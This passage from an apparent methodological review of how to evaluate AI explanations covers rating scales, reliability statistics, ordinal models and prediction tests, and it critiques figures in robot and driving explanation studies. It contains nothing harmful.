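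Comprehension questions used to screen raters should be about the scene, such as where the robot was trying to go. Someone who cannot say what the explanation meant may have read it carefully and found it confusing, so they should not be screened out.

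## Collecting ratings and measuring their spread

After finding suitable raters, researchers must decide what to ask them. Cruz and colleagues used a single usefulness rating. Other trials use questionnaires with several items, or ask people to choose between explanations side by side. Researchers must also interpret the differences between raters, not just the averages, and the 2022 robot trial shows how easily these differences can mislead.

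### One item, several items or a ranking

A single item is quick to answer, so Cruz and colleagues could ask about eight moves in 12 minutes. But one person may take "useful" to mean useful for operating the robot, and another may take it to mean interesting. Researchers also can't tell from a single answer whether someone misread the question. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) notes that single items are usually less reliable than several items together. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) adds that researchers rarely check the quality of single items or questionnaires they have written themselves.

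For their next trial, Cruz and colleagues pointed to the measures developed in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). These include an explanation satisfaction scale with eight statements, which people usually rate on a five-point scale. The statements cover whether people understand the explanation and find it satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful for their goals, and whether they learn from it how to use the system, how accurate the system is and when to trust it. The questions in the driving study by Gyevnar and colleagues closely match four of these.

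The evidence for the scale is thin. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a research meeting whether each item was essential, and dropped a ninth item about irrelevant details because many found it confusing. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good explanations and deliberately bad ones that contained errors. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. Eight five-point items cannot add up to more than 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version of the scale. Even a significant difference would not have shown that the scale can distinguish between two decent explanations.

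Some items could also favour one type of explanation. A changed-action counterfactual contains an extra fact, so people may rate it as more detailed and complete even if they don't find it more helpful. Researchers who use the scale should therefore report the score for each item as well as the average.

Ranking avoids the problem that some people give high ratings to everything. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) compared ratings with pairwise choices for computer-generated gestures. People agreed with each other more when they chose between two gestures, and they took 25 seconds per comparison, compared with 31 when they gave ratings. But the two methods ranked the gestures in only moderately similar orders, so the choice of method can affect a trial's result.

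Ranking works badly when the items barely differ. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), rankings were more reliable than seven-point ratings for the coherence of summaries, but not for repetition. Most summaries had no repetition and so got the top rating, and people who had to rank them without ties may have done so arbitrarily. A trial should therefore let people say they have no preference.

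A ranking also doesn't show whether any of the explanations are good. Non-experts in the robot trial rated changed-action answers with Q-values only 2.50 out of 10, though they might have ranked them above standalone ones. It is sensible to collect ratings first and a side-by-side choice at the end, as Winikoff did.

### Cronbach's alpha

Researchers who average several items usually report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items move together. If the items have equal variances (the variance is the SD squared), the formula is:

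α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of items and r is their average correlation. Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation of 0.71 for their eight-item scale. One of these figures is probably wrong, because eight items with an average correlation of 0.71 would give an alpha of 0.95, and an alpha of 0.86 would require an average correlation of 0.43.

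Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, report that recommended values of alpha range from 0.70 to 0.95, and warn that a value above 0.90 may mean that some items repeat each other. They add that alpha describes one sample's answers, so each trial has to calculate its own. For example, *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.746 for its German translation of the satisfaction scale.

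A high alpha does not show that the items measure a single quality, because adding items raises alpha. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* cites a calculation in which a scale measuring three unrelated things has an alpha of 0.28 with six items and 0.64 with 18. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Rejoinder*, describe alpha as a lower bound on a score's reliability, not as an index of how many qualities the items measure.

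A high alpha also doesn't show that raters agree. If one person gives an explanation 5 on every item and another gives it 1 on every item, the items are perfectly correlated even though the two people strongly disagree.

### When different qualities get the same rating

For *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), Domnich, Välja and colleagues asked 206 people to rate 30 explanations on eight qualities, and kept the answers of 196. Their dataset, CounterEval, covers changed-circumstance counterfactuals for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. In one explanation, a woman with a high-school education would need a Bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary.

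The researchers deliberately varied most of the qualities, so some explanations recommended impossible changes, such as a different age, and others left obvious gaps. Still, people's ratings of the different qualities mostly rose and fell together. Among the seven specific qualities, the only pair that didn't was complexity and fairness. Domnich and colleagues suggest that people judge an explanation as a whole and let that judgement affect every answer.

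In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) used the other seven ratings to predict overall satisfaction. These ratings together accounted for 76% of its variance. The strongest predictors were feasibility (whether people could make the suggested changes) and trust (whether they believed the changes would work). With both removed, the remaining five accounted for 58%.

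Part of this result comes from the wording, because the satisfaction and trust questions were nearly the same. The satisfaction question was whether the explanation showed how to reach a different outcome, and the trust question was whether the suggested changes would bring that outcome about. The result is also weak evidence about the robot, because its answers did not recommend any changes.

Domnich and colleagues argue that asking about several qualities helps to show why an explanation succeeds. It can do so when ratings of those qualities vary independently, as ratings of understandability partly did in their data. But higher ratings for counterfactuals on five closely related qualities show only one preference. The full CounterEval survey required 240 ratings and took people 42 minutes on average. A trial of robot explanations would often do better to ask two or three questions and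 use the time saved to show more situations.

### Whether software can replace the raters

Ratings are expensive to collect, so developers often judge counterfactuals with formulas instead. Common formulas count the features a counterfactual changes or measure its distance from the original case. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such metrics with ratings from 167 people. The 85 explanations were again changed-circumstance counterfactuals for classifiers, and they concerned poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each participant answered five questions about each of 12 explanations, so each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings.

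Only one of the seven metrics, the "trust score", correlated significantly with the combined rating across all the explanations. It compares the counterfactual's distance from its new category with its distance from the nearest other category. Its correlation was 0.31, and the other six were all below 0.1 in size. Several metrics correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms and some correlated positively for obesity, but none correlated significantly for heart disease. Combining the metrics helped little, and most of the resulting models predicted ratings worse than guessing the average.

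The direction of these correlations is uncertain. Participants answered from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so a low number was favourable, and Liedeker and colleagues do not mention reversing the scale. They take the negative correlations for mushrooms to mean that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. If they did not reverse the scale, the correlations mean that people preferred more and larger changes.

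The main conclusion depends on the quality of the ratings, but not on the direction. The five questions had an alpha of 0.88. However, individual raters agreed little with each other, and their averages had only modest reliability. No metric can closely match an average that would change with a new set of raters. With 25 to 30 explanations per topic, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. The study gives developers good reason not to rely on these metrics, but it does not show that better metrics are impossible.

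Neither this study nor CounterEval included standalone explanations or a system that takes a series of actions. Both help researchers decide how to collect ratings, but neither provides evidence about whether people prefer counterfactuals.

### What a large spread can mean

Two trials can have the same SD for completely different reasons. Suppose three people each rate explanations of the same three situations, and consider three invented sets of results:

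| Reason for the spread | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People differ | 2, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 5 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Situations differ | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8 |
| People differ about situations, or answer inconsistently | 2, 5, 8 | 5, 8, 2 | 8, 2, 5 |

Every row contains the same nine numbers, with a mean of 5 and an SD of 2.6. In the first row, some people are more generous than others. In the second, everyone agrees that the third explanation is best. In the third, either people have different tastes or they answer partly at random.

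Repeating some questions can help separate differences of opinion between people from inconsistency in each person's ratings. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people judged the same images again after five months. Their new scores correlated at 0.79 with their old ones, compared with about 0.67 between different people. Much of the apparent disagreement between people was therefore inconsistency within each person's ratings. A short trial could repeat one or two situations near the end, although people may remember their first answers.

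Agreement between raters needs its own measure. A common one is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the explanations. It would be 1 for the second row of the table, where everyone gives the same ratings, and would show no agreement for the other two rows.

A rough estimate from CounterEval's published figures is that about 40% of the variance in satisfaction ratings came from differences between explanations, and the rest from differences between people and from inconsistency. The ratings had a variance of about 3.0, judging by the errors of the models that predicted them, and the averages for the 30 explanations had a variance of 1.23 (SD 1.11). The share from explanations would probably have been smaller if the researchers had not designed some of them to be bad.

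Averaging over many raters makes a result more reliable, even when individual raters agree little. The formula for alpha gives the reliability of the average, with raters in place of items and the intraclass correlation in place of r. For example, if the intraclass correlation is 0.05, the average over 24 raters has a reliability of 0.56.

### Did people agree more about percentages?

Cruz and colleagues write in their abstract that non-experts rated probability-based explanations "higher and with less variance" than technical ones. But the non-experts' ratings varied more for the probability-based explanations (SD 2.80) than for the technical ones (SD 2.49).

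The claim does hold for the sample as a whole, and the two groups they report separately show why. Total variance is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between their means. The 84 non-experts make up 79.2% of these 106 people, and the 22 experts make up 20.8%. For technical answers:

- Within groups: 0.792 × 2.49² + 0.208 × 2.06² = 5.79
- Between groups: 0.792 × 0.208 × (7.33 − 1.94)² = 4.78
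- Total: 10.57, which gives an SD of 3.25

For probability-based answers:

- Within groups: 0.792 × 2.80² + 0.208 × 1.18² = 6.50
- Between groups: 0.792 × 0.208 × (8.36 − 7.56)² = 0.11
- Total: 6.61, which gives an SD of 2.57

The figures use unrounded shares. Within the groups, the average variance was larger for probability-based answers. Total variance was smaller for these answers only because experts and non-experts disagreed strongly about Q-values and hardly at all about percentages. The smaller total doesn't mean that non-experts agreed more with each other about percentages.

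This calculation leaves out the 77 people in neither group, because the paper does not report their ratings separately. It also assumes that both groups saw the two wordings about equally often. Cruz and colleagues could repeat it with all 183 participants.

The plots behind their claim show the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the ratings, so they leave out a minority with extreme views. Suppose ten people rate an explanation 0, 0, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 and 9. The interquartile range is only 1, but the SD is 3.6 because two people found the explanation useless. A trial should report both measures, because a designer may care a great deal about such a minority.

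### How the ends of the scale limit spread

Ratings near either end of a scale have less room to vary. The SD is largest for a given mean when everyone answers either 0 or 10. If the mean is m, then a share m/10 of people must have answered 10 and the rest 0. The variance is therefore:

(m/10) × (10 − m)² + (1 − m/10) × m² = m(10 − m)

The largest possible SD is √(m(10 − m)), apart from a tiny correction in real samples. It is 5 when the mean is 5, but only 3 when the mean is 1 or 9. Mestdagh (2017), in *Sidelining the mean*, proves the general result for any bounded scale and divides the observed SD by this maximum to get a relative SD. The table applies that to the robot trial:

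| Group and wording | Standalone: SD (share of maximum) | Changed-action: SD (share of maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, technical | 2.15 (62%) | 2.68 (62%) |
| Non-experts, probability-based | 2.93 (66%) | 2.63 (64%) |
| Experts, technical | 2.06 (47%) | 2.08 (47%) |
| Experts, probability-based | 1.16 (33%) | 1.17 (30%) |

The raw SDs do not differ consistently between standalone and changed-action explanations. Among non-experts, changed-action explanations have a larger SD than standalone ones for Q-values and a smaller SD for percentages. The relative SDs are almost the same for both types in every row, so the raw differences may reflect only how close each mean is to the end of the scale.

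The same adjustment nearly removes the difference between wordings for non-experts. Their overall SD was 2.49 for technical answers (63% of the maximum) and 2.80 for probability-based answers (65%). Experts' ratings were still closer together for probability-based answers (32%) than for technical ones (47%), but there were only 22 experts.

Each of these SDs also combines four situations. For probability-based changed-action answers, the t-score against the midpoint was 24.8 for the simulated humanoid's move and 4.8 for the sorting arm's. People evidently viewed the answers in these two situations very differently, so part of the spread comes from differences between situations rather than disagreement about any one of them.

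### When to treat ratings as ordered categories

Means and SDs treat ratings as plain numbers, as if the step from 4 to 5 were the same size as the step from 9 to 10. Strictly, ratings only put answers in order. An ordinal model instead assumes that each person has an underlying opinion on a continuous scale, and that a series of thresholds divides this scale into the available ratings. In an ordered-probit model, opinions follow a normal curve with mean μ and SD σ, and the chance of a rating of k or lower is:

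P(rating ≤ k) = Φ((τₖ − μ) / σ)

Here τₖ is the threshold between k and the next rating, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Researchers estimate the thresholds from the data and then compare μ across explanation types.

Suppose opinions of two explanations both average 9, and people round their opinion to the nearest whole number from 0 to 10. If opinions of the first have an SD of 1, its average rating is 8.9. If opinions of the second have an SD of 3, its average rating is 8.2, because the people who like it most can't rate it above 10, while those who like it least can still give it a 5. The ratings differ by 0.7 points even though the average opinion is the same. That difference is slightly larger than the 0.63 points by which non-experts in the robot trial preferred changed-action answers with percentages.

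Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, show that treating ratings as numbers can create a false difference like this one, or hide or reverse a real one. According to the paper, averaging several items does not solve the problem. An ordered-probit model can solve it in the example, but only if researchers let σ differ between the explanations. The simplest versions use the same σ for both.

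Few researchers use these models. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, reviewed 94 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They counted 84 t-tests on ordinal data and only ten analyses with cumulative link models, the family that includes ordered probit. They also warn that some popular rank-based alternatives, including the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, still subtract one rating from another, which treats the steps between ratings as equal.

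In practice, linear and ordinal models often give the same answer. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) used both to analyse seven-point ratings of captions and found the same significant effects, even for ratings of understanding, where up to 37% of answers were at the top of the scale.

The choice of model matters most when a difference is small, the averages are near an end of the scale and the spreads differ. The robot trial's gap of 5.62 points between percentages and Q-values is far too large for the choice of model to be a concern. Its gap of 0.63 points is small enough to check with an ordinal model, which requires the individual ratings.

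### What to publish

Card and colleagues' 2020 paper *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) asks researchers who collect ratings of computer-written text to share their raw data and to use mixed-effects models, as the driving study did. Trials of explanations should do the same. A useful publication would include:

- every rating on its own row, with anonymous codes for the person and situation, the type and wording of the explanation, and its place in the order
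- the exact questions and response labels, including which end of the scale is favourable
- the number of people who chose each rating, for every explanation
- the mean, SD and interquartile range for each type of explanation, by situation and by group of raters
- estimates of how much variance comes from people, from situations and from what remains
- alpha for any multi-item scale, calculated from the trial's own data, and a separate measure of agreement between raters
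- the ratings of people the researchers excluded, with the reasons
- the analysis code, with results from an ordinal model beside those from a linear one

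## Testing whether explanations improve prediction and judgement

The 2022 robot trial collected only ratings, so it does not show whether the non-experts who preferred changed-action counterfactuals understood the robot any better. Other researchers have tested understanding directly, often with a prediction test.

### Building a prediction test

Most prediction tests have two phases. In the learning phase, people watch the system act in several situations and read an explanation each time. In the testing phase, they see new situations without explanations and say what the system would do. The researchers get the correct answers by running the system. In *RACCER* (2023), for example, which compares two ways of generating counterfactuals, people study ten situations for each agent and then predict its actions.

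The test situations must be new, because people can answer repeated ones from memory. They should also be no harder than the ones people learned from. Warren and colleagues divided 80 cases at random into two sets. Half of each group learned from the first set and took the test on the second, and the other half did the reverse.

The choice of test questions can favour one type of explanation. A changed-circumstance counterfactual almost answers "what would the robot do if a box blocked its way?", while a changed-action counterfactual gives more information about how good the other options were. A fair test includes both kinds of question, and some that neither explanation answers directly, such as which way the robot would go from a different starting position.

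Participants may also answer with what they would do themselves. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) instructs people to predict a language model's yes-or-no answers even if they think those answers are wrong. Such instructions may not be enough. In one of Celar and Byrne's experiments, the drink-driving app got every case wrong. After seeing 16 of its decisions, people predicted 16 more, but they matched the app only 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They evidently relied on what they already knew about alcohol.

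Celar and Byrne also presented the same cases as an app's judgements about whether chemicals were safe to handle, with technical terms replacing weight, units of alcohol and so on. Few people have strong beliefs about such things, and participants' predictions of the faulty app were close to chance (52%). Another safeguard is to vary the system's rules. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022), different groups predict the judgements of robots that follow three different moral principles, and nobody's own morals are likely to match all three.

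A group without explanations shows how much people can predict from common sense and practice. An alternative is to test the same people before and after they read an explanation. In the language-model study, people guess the model's answer, read an explanation, and guess again. This design needs fewer participants, but people may improve just from seeing the question a second time. It also measures how much an explanation helps while people are reading it, not what they remember later.

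### Scoring the answers

The simplest score is the share of correct answers. Readers need to compare it with chance, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four.

A "don't know" option discourages guessing but complicates the scoring. Love and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. People chose from three possible robot decisions, so someone guessing at random would average ⅓ − ⅔ = −0.33, while someone who knew equally little but answered "I don't know" would score 0. A group could therefore score higher just by being more cautious.

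The penalty for a wrong answer should be 1/(k − 1) points, where k is the number of options apart from "don't know", so that guessing scores 0 on average. With three such options, a wrong answer should lose half a point.

### A robot in an entrance hall

Love and colleagues' robot spent four days trying to start conversations. It greeted the person who seemed most engaged, judging by distance and eye contact, provided that it had detected them clearly enough. Otherwise it made a general greeting. People who came up to its tablet saw a picture of its latest decision, with one of three texts:

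- Description: it had tried to get Person A to talk to it.
- Explanation: it had done so because Person A was looking at it.
- Explanation plus counterfactual: the same, and if Person A had not been looking, it would have tried Person B.

Participants then imagined that a person called Bob was also there. They answered one question about what the robot would do if some fact about Bob were different, such as whether he was looking at it. For people who had read an explanation, the question was about the same kind of fact as the explanation.

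| Text | People | Mean score (SD) | Approximate answers: right, wrong, don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 30 | 0.06 (0.94) | 14, 12, 4 |
| Explanation | 31 | 0.23 (0.89) | 16, 9, 6 |
| Explanation plus counterfactual | 31 | 0.03 (0.91) | 13, 12, 6 |

The last column is worked out from the means and SDs, so the counts may be slightly off.

Love and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people predict the robot's behaviour, but that adding a counterfactual cancelled the benefit. They suggest that the extra sentence may have overloaded people. They also suggest it may have given a false impression of the robot's intentions, for instance that it would rather have talked to Person B and had settled for Person A.

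The published averages do not support a claim of harm. The two explanation groups differ by 0.20 points, with a standard error of 0.23 (t ≈ 0.87, p ≈ 0.4). The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.66 points to a gain of 0.26. But the paper reports a significant loss from its regression (F = 6.62, p < 0.05). In an ordinary regression with one predictor, F is the square of the t-score, so it should have been about 0.8. The paper calls the analysis a logistic regression, which normally predicts a yes-or-no outcome. It does not explain how the analysis handled three possible scores. The individual answers would show which figure is right.

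The benefit of the explanation alone is just as uncertain, since its t-score against the description is about 0.7. The trial showed no sign of a gain from the counterfactual, even though the test question, like the counterfactual, was about a change of circumstance. With one question per person, however, the trial could easily have missed a modest gain.

### More questions about a simpler system

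Warren and colleagues asked each of their 127 participants 80 questions. For the first 40, participants predicted whether the drink-driving app would judge someone over the limit, then saw the correct answer with a counterfactual explanation, a causal one or a bare description. For the last 40, they got neither feedback nor explanations.

| Group | Correct predictions in both phases |
|---|---|
| Changed-circumstance counterfactual | 63.6% |
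| Causal (standalone) | 61.4% |
| Description only | 59.0% |

The counterfactual group did significantly better than the description group (p = 0.003), but by only about four cases in 80. It did not do significantly better than the causal group (p = 0.25), even though its explanations gave people an extra clue about where the limit was.

The counterfactual group's small advantage did not grow between the phases. All the groups improved by similar amounts, and only on questions about a person's sex or whether their stomach was full, which each have two possible values. This improvement seems more likely to come from practice than from the explanations.

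Celar and Byrne matched the content of the two explanations more closely. Their 177 participants predicted the app's decisions equally well after counterfactual and causal explanations (p = 0.71).

In a second experiment, 173 people instead imagined that each new case described themselves and decided whether they would be prepared to drive, or to handle the chemical. The researchers counted a decision as accurate if it agreed with the app. This time the counterfactual group was more accurate (p = 0.03).

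The advantage was uneven, however. Counterfactuals led to clearly better decisions in eight of the 16 cases and causal explanations in six. The better explanation was the one that mentioned danger, which was the counterfactual when the person was safe ("would have been over the limit") and the causal explanation when they were not ("was over the limit"). Mentioning a bad outcome may therefore matter more than the type of explanation. The scoring also counts it as a mistake to refuse to drive when the app would allow it, although many people would call refusing sensible.

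### Changed-action counterfactuals

The robot trial's explanations were changed-action counterfactuals, and three studies have tested something similar.

Amitai and colleagues compared COViz, their videos of a simulated car's second-best action, with bar charts that split the car's expected reward into parts such as speed and lane changes. When shown alone, the charts covered only the chosen action, so they were a kind of standalone explanation. Participants studied four scenes for each of three cars and judged which of two factors weighed more in each car's decisions.

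| Aid | Correct, between-subjects study | Correct, within-subjects study |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31% | Not tested |
| Counterfactual video | 42% | 40% |
| Reward chart | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

The video and the chart did not differ significantly in either study (p = 0.22 and 0.064), and the combination clearly beat either one alone. Amitai and colleagues conclude that the two complement each other, because the chart shows why the car chose an action and the video shows what would have happened under the alternative.

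The chart in the combined version also included bars for the second-best action, so people may have done better because they could compare two sets of bars, with little help from the video. Testing a group that saw the fuller chart without the video would show how much the video helped.

The chance level is also unclear. Amitai and colleagues write that each aid alone led to better results than guessing. This can be true only if guessing would score less than 42%, but guessing between two priorities would score 50%.

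*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) used a neater comparison. Its program takes a simulated car crash and searches for a slightly different sequence of earlier actions that would have avoided it. One group saw which action to change and what to do instead. The other group saw only which action to change, so the two explanations differed only in whether they included the alternative action.

Sixty people studied ten crashes with explanations and then answered questions about nine new ones. They identified the right action to change in 42.59% of cases with counterfactuals and 42.22% without. The people given counterfactuals had seen ten successful corrections, but they worked out how to prevent the new crashes in only 17.03% of cases, compared with 18.5% for the others. If each group had 30 people, the two differences are one answer and four answers out of 270. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that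 the task, which involved following a chain of several actions, may have been too complex for counterfactuals alone to explain.

The driving study that Winikoff cites for its result on accountability appears to be the one described in detail in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022). The study's 101 participants looked at 24 illustrated traffic scenes with one of four types of explanation. The traffic kept to the right and obeyed some invented road signs, so that British drivers would have to learn the rules too. Participants then took a 30-question quiz with four options per question, where guessing would give an average score of 7.5.

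| Explanation | What it contained | Mean quiz score (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| "Why not" | Why the car could not do something else, with the road rule | 20.2 (4.43) |
| "Why" | Why the car acted as it did, with the road rule | 17.8 (4.03) |
| "What" | What the car was doing | 16.1 (2.94) |
| "What if" | What would follow if the car took some action | 15.5 (3.12) |

The "why not" explanations are contrastive but not counterfactual. An example is that the car could not continue because a vehicle had pulled out in front of it from a side road. On the whole quiz, people did not score significantly higher with "why not" explanations than with "why" explanations. They did score significantly higher on the ten questions about who had broken a rule (p = 0.007) and, more narrowly, on the ten about what the car would do next (p = 0.04). On the other ten, which asked people to choose the best account of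 a scene, the average score was highest with "why" explanations.

The "what if" explanations are the closest of the four to changed-action counterfactuals, and people who read them had the lowest average. These explanations gave an outcome but no reason or rule, so people had little to apply to new scenes. The robot's answers were similarly limited, because knowing that moving right would have given an 89.7% chance is not enough to predict what the robot would do in another room.

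### Larger gains over no explanation

Counterfactuals have done much better in trials where the other group got no explanation. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested 70 people on a simulated robot that failed to make coffee. The researchers had trained it in one fixed kitchen and then removed, moved or blocked an object. Everyone watched a video and saw four snapshots of the attempt. The explanation group also saw, beside each snapshot, an image of how the scene would have had to look for the robot to take the right action.

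Participants chose one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| Change to the kitchen | Correct with images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Needed object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Needed object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Needed object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

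The difference is large and significant in every scenario. The images did not slow people down, since both groups took about the same time. But participants had to diagnose a failure they had just seen, not predict a new action, and an image that shows a missing object in its usual place nearly reveals the answer. A standalone message such as "I expected the cup to be on the table" might have worked just as well.

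Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) also found a gain in *GANterfactual-RL*. They trained three agents to play Pacman with different priorities and asked participants to work out which objects mattered most to each agent. Some participants saw only typical moments from the games. Others also saw altered images, made by either an older program or a new one, that were meant to show scenes where the agent would have moved differently. Participants averaged 0.8 out of 3 points without the altered images, 1.18 with the older program's images and 1.65 with the new program's.

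Depending on the agent, only 46% to 59% of the new program's images would have made the agent take the intended action. People seem to have learned something useful from explanations that were often wrong, perhaps because the images still changed the objects that mattered.

### Do people prefer the explanations that help them?

Five of these studies collected ratings as well as test results:

| Study | Test result | Ratings |
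|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Counterfactual and causal about equal | Counterfactual higher for satisfaction (27.8 against 22.8 out of 40) and trust (26.2 against 20.2) |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | With and without the alternative about equal | Counterfactual more useful, detailed and actionable |
| Amitai and colleagues | Video and chart together best | No significant difference in satisfaction |
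| Huber and colleagues | New counterfactual images best | Satisfaction no higher than without images |
| Singh and colleagues | Counterfactual images best | Counterfactual images higher for satisfaction and trust |

Test results and ratings disagree in both directions. In the first two rows, people preferred counterfactuals, although these had not clearly helped them more than standalone explanations had. In the next two, people did better with an aid but did not rate it higher. The test results and ratings agree only in the last row.

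In the within-subjects study by Amitai and colleagues, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination of video and chart last, and 28 ranked the video alone first. In the between-subjects study, people with neither aid had the lowest scores and the highest average satisfaction, at 5.4 out of 7, though this could be due to chance. In the Pacman study, people without counterfactual images were significantly more satisfied than people who saw the older program's images (p = 0.004 after the first task and 0.008 after the second). For the new program's images, Huber and colleagues tested only whether satisfaction was higher. After the first task, the comparison with the group without images gave a p-value of 0.996, which means that the difference was strongly in the opposite direction.

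Omeiza found a similar mismatch. People rated "why" explanations highest (3.83 out of 5, against 3.34 for "why not"), but "why not" explanations led to the highest average quiz score.

Some of these mismatches may be partly statistical. A nine-question test can miss a small gain in understanding that a rating scale would pick up. Gajcin and Dusparic also used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double their p-values, and only one of the three preferences in the table, the one for detail, would remain significant.

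### Two ways to read the gap

One reading is that people's ratings of their own understanding are misleading. In Gajcin and Dusparic's trial, people who saw counterfactuals reported more confidence in their understanding but were no better at identifying mistakes. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier trial by van der Waa and colleagues of an app that recommended insulin doses. People who saw contrastive rules said they understood the app better than people without explanations did, but they predicted its advice no better and tended to follow it even when it was wrong. Warren and colleagues worry that such explanations could make people trust a system without learning how it works. People are prone to this because they tend to overestimate how well they understand even everyday mechanisms.

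On the other reading, ratings measure something people value in its own right. One participant who saw the combined video and chart wrote that it was "too confusing for me". The effort of reading an explanation matters, and people who dislike an explanation may stop reading it once nobody is paying them. The people who called Gajcin and Dusparic's counterfactuals more detailed and actionable were also right, because only those explanations included what to do instead.

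In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) studied people's understanding of a robot over several weeks. They treat tested and self-reported understanding as complementary measures that may diverge.

The right reading depends on what the question asked. A test can show that someone is wrong to say an explanation helped them understand the system, but not that they are wrong to say it was pleasant or detailed. The word "useful", which Cruz and colleagues chose for the robot trial, could express either kind of claim. The non-experts' preference is therefore evidence that changed-action explanations appealed to them slightly more, but little evidence about whether they would predict the robot's next move better.

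Counterfactuals may also help with tasks that these tests left out. In Buçinca and colleagues' study of exercise recommendations, people made better unaided choices after contrastive explanations with a well-chosen foil than after standalone ones. Celar and Byrne found a benefit for personal decisions but not for predictions. A poor result on one test does not show that people were wrong to find an explanation useful for something else.

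### Testing whether people trust a system when they should

Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system where it is reliable and not elsewhere. A rating cannot show this because it does not measure whether people can tell good decisions from bad ones.

A better test includes some of the system's mistakes. Suppose a robot proposes ten routes, of which seven are good and three are bad, and people accept or reject each one. Here are two invented groups:

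| Explanation | Good routes accepted | Bad routes rejected | Correct decisions | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 6 of 7 | 2 of 3 | 8 of 10 | 3.4 |
| Counterfactual | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 7 of 10 | 4.1 |

The counterfactual group trusts the robot more but makes worse decisions, because it accepts every proposal. Researchers should report acceptance of good and bad proposals separately, since an explanation that makes people more suspicious of all proposals can also increase the total number of correct decisions if the system is often wrong.

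Huber and colleagues tested calibration differently, by asking people which Pacman agent should play for them to score the most points or survive the longest. Neither type of counterfactual image improved these choices, even though both groups that saw them had scored higher on average on the test of the agents' priorities. The researchers point out that the choice also requires knowledge of the game. For example, an aggressive agent can earn more points by eating ghosts than an agent that survives longer, but many people assume that longer survival means a higher score.

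Omeiza's participants mostly trusted self-driving cars less after the study, whichever explanations they had read, and the change in their trust was unrelated to their quiz scores. Some loss of trust may have been reasonable, because they had just seen near misses and collisions. In the coffee trial by Singh and colleagues, the robot failed every time, but the explanation group trusted it more. This would be sensible if people had learned when the robot could cope, but the trial did not test that. Winikoff's trial did not test whether people knew when to rely on the systems either, so the same question applies to its result on trust.

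### Choosing the outcomes for a trial

The right measure depends on what the researchers want to claim:

| Claim about the explanation | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| People like it or would choose to read it | Ratings and a side-by-side choice |
| It helps people anticipate the system | Predictions in new situations |
| It helps people find faults or assign responsibility | Diagnosis of failures, some with different causes from those explained |
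| It helps people rely on the system at the right times | Decisions to accept or reject good and bad proposals |
| It teaches people to do the task themselves | Unaided decisions after the explanations have gone |

Ratings alone may be enough to choose between two wordings that a prediction test has already shown to work equally well. A prediction test alone is suitable when people, such as trained operators, must use the system whether or not they like its explanations. A household robot probably needs both ratings and a prediction test, because its owner can ignore tiresome explanations and may be harmed by misleading ones. If the robot can make serious mistakes, the trial should also test whether users' trust is calibrated.

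An explanation may also help with some questions about a system's behaviour but not others. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) scored explanations of driving by how well a separate language model could use them to predict a car's goal and its actions. With four of the five language models, their method improved goal prediction by 23% over the alternatives, but action prediction was about the same, a difference that a single combined score would have hidden. Screening draft explanations with a language model is cheap, but it cannot establish that people would learn the same things from them.

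When a trial includes both ratings and a test, collecting the ratings first is safer. Warren and colleagues collected theirs after the last of the 80 predictions, so some people may have been rating how hard they had found the questions. Celar and Byrne avoided this by asking people how helpful each explanation was as soon as they had read it. People still preferred counterfactuals but predicted no better with them, so task order cannot fully explain the gap between preference and prediction.

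Researchers should also choose one main outcome before they collect data, just as they should fix their rules for excluding people. A trial with eight ratings and three test scores has eleven chances to produce a significant result.

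## How many people and situations a trial needs

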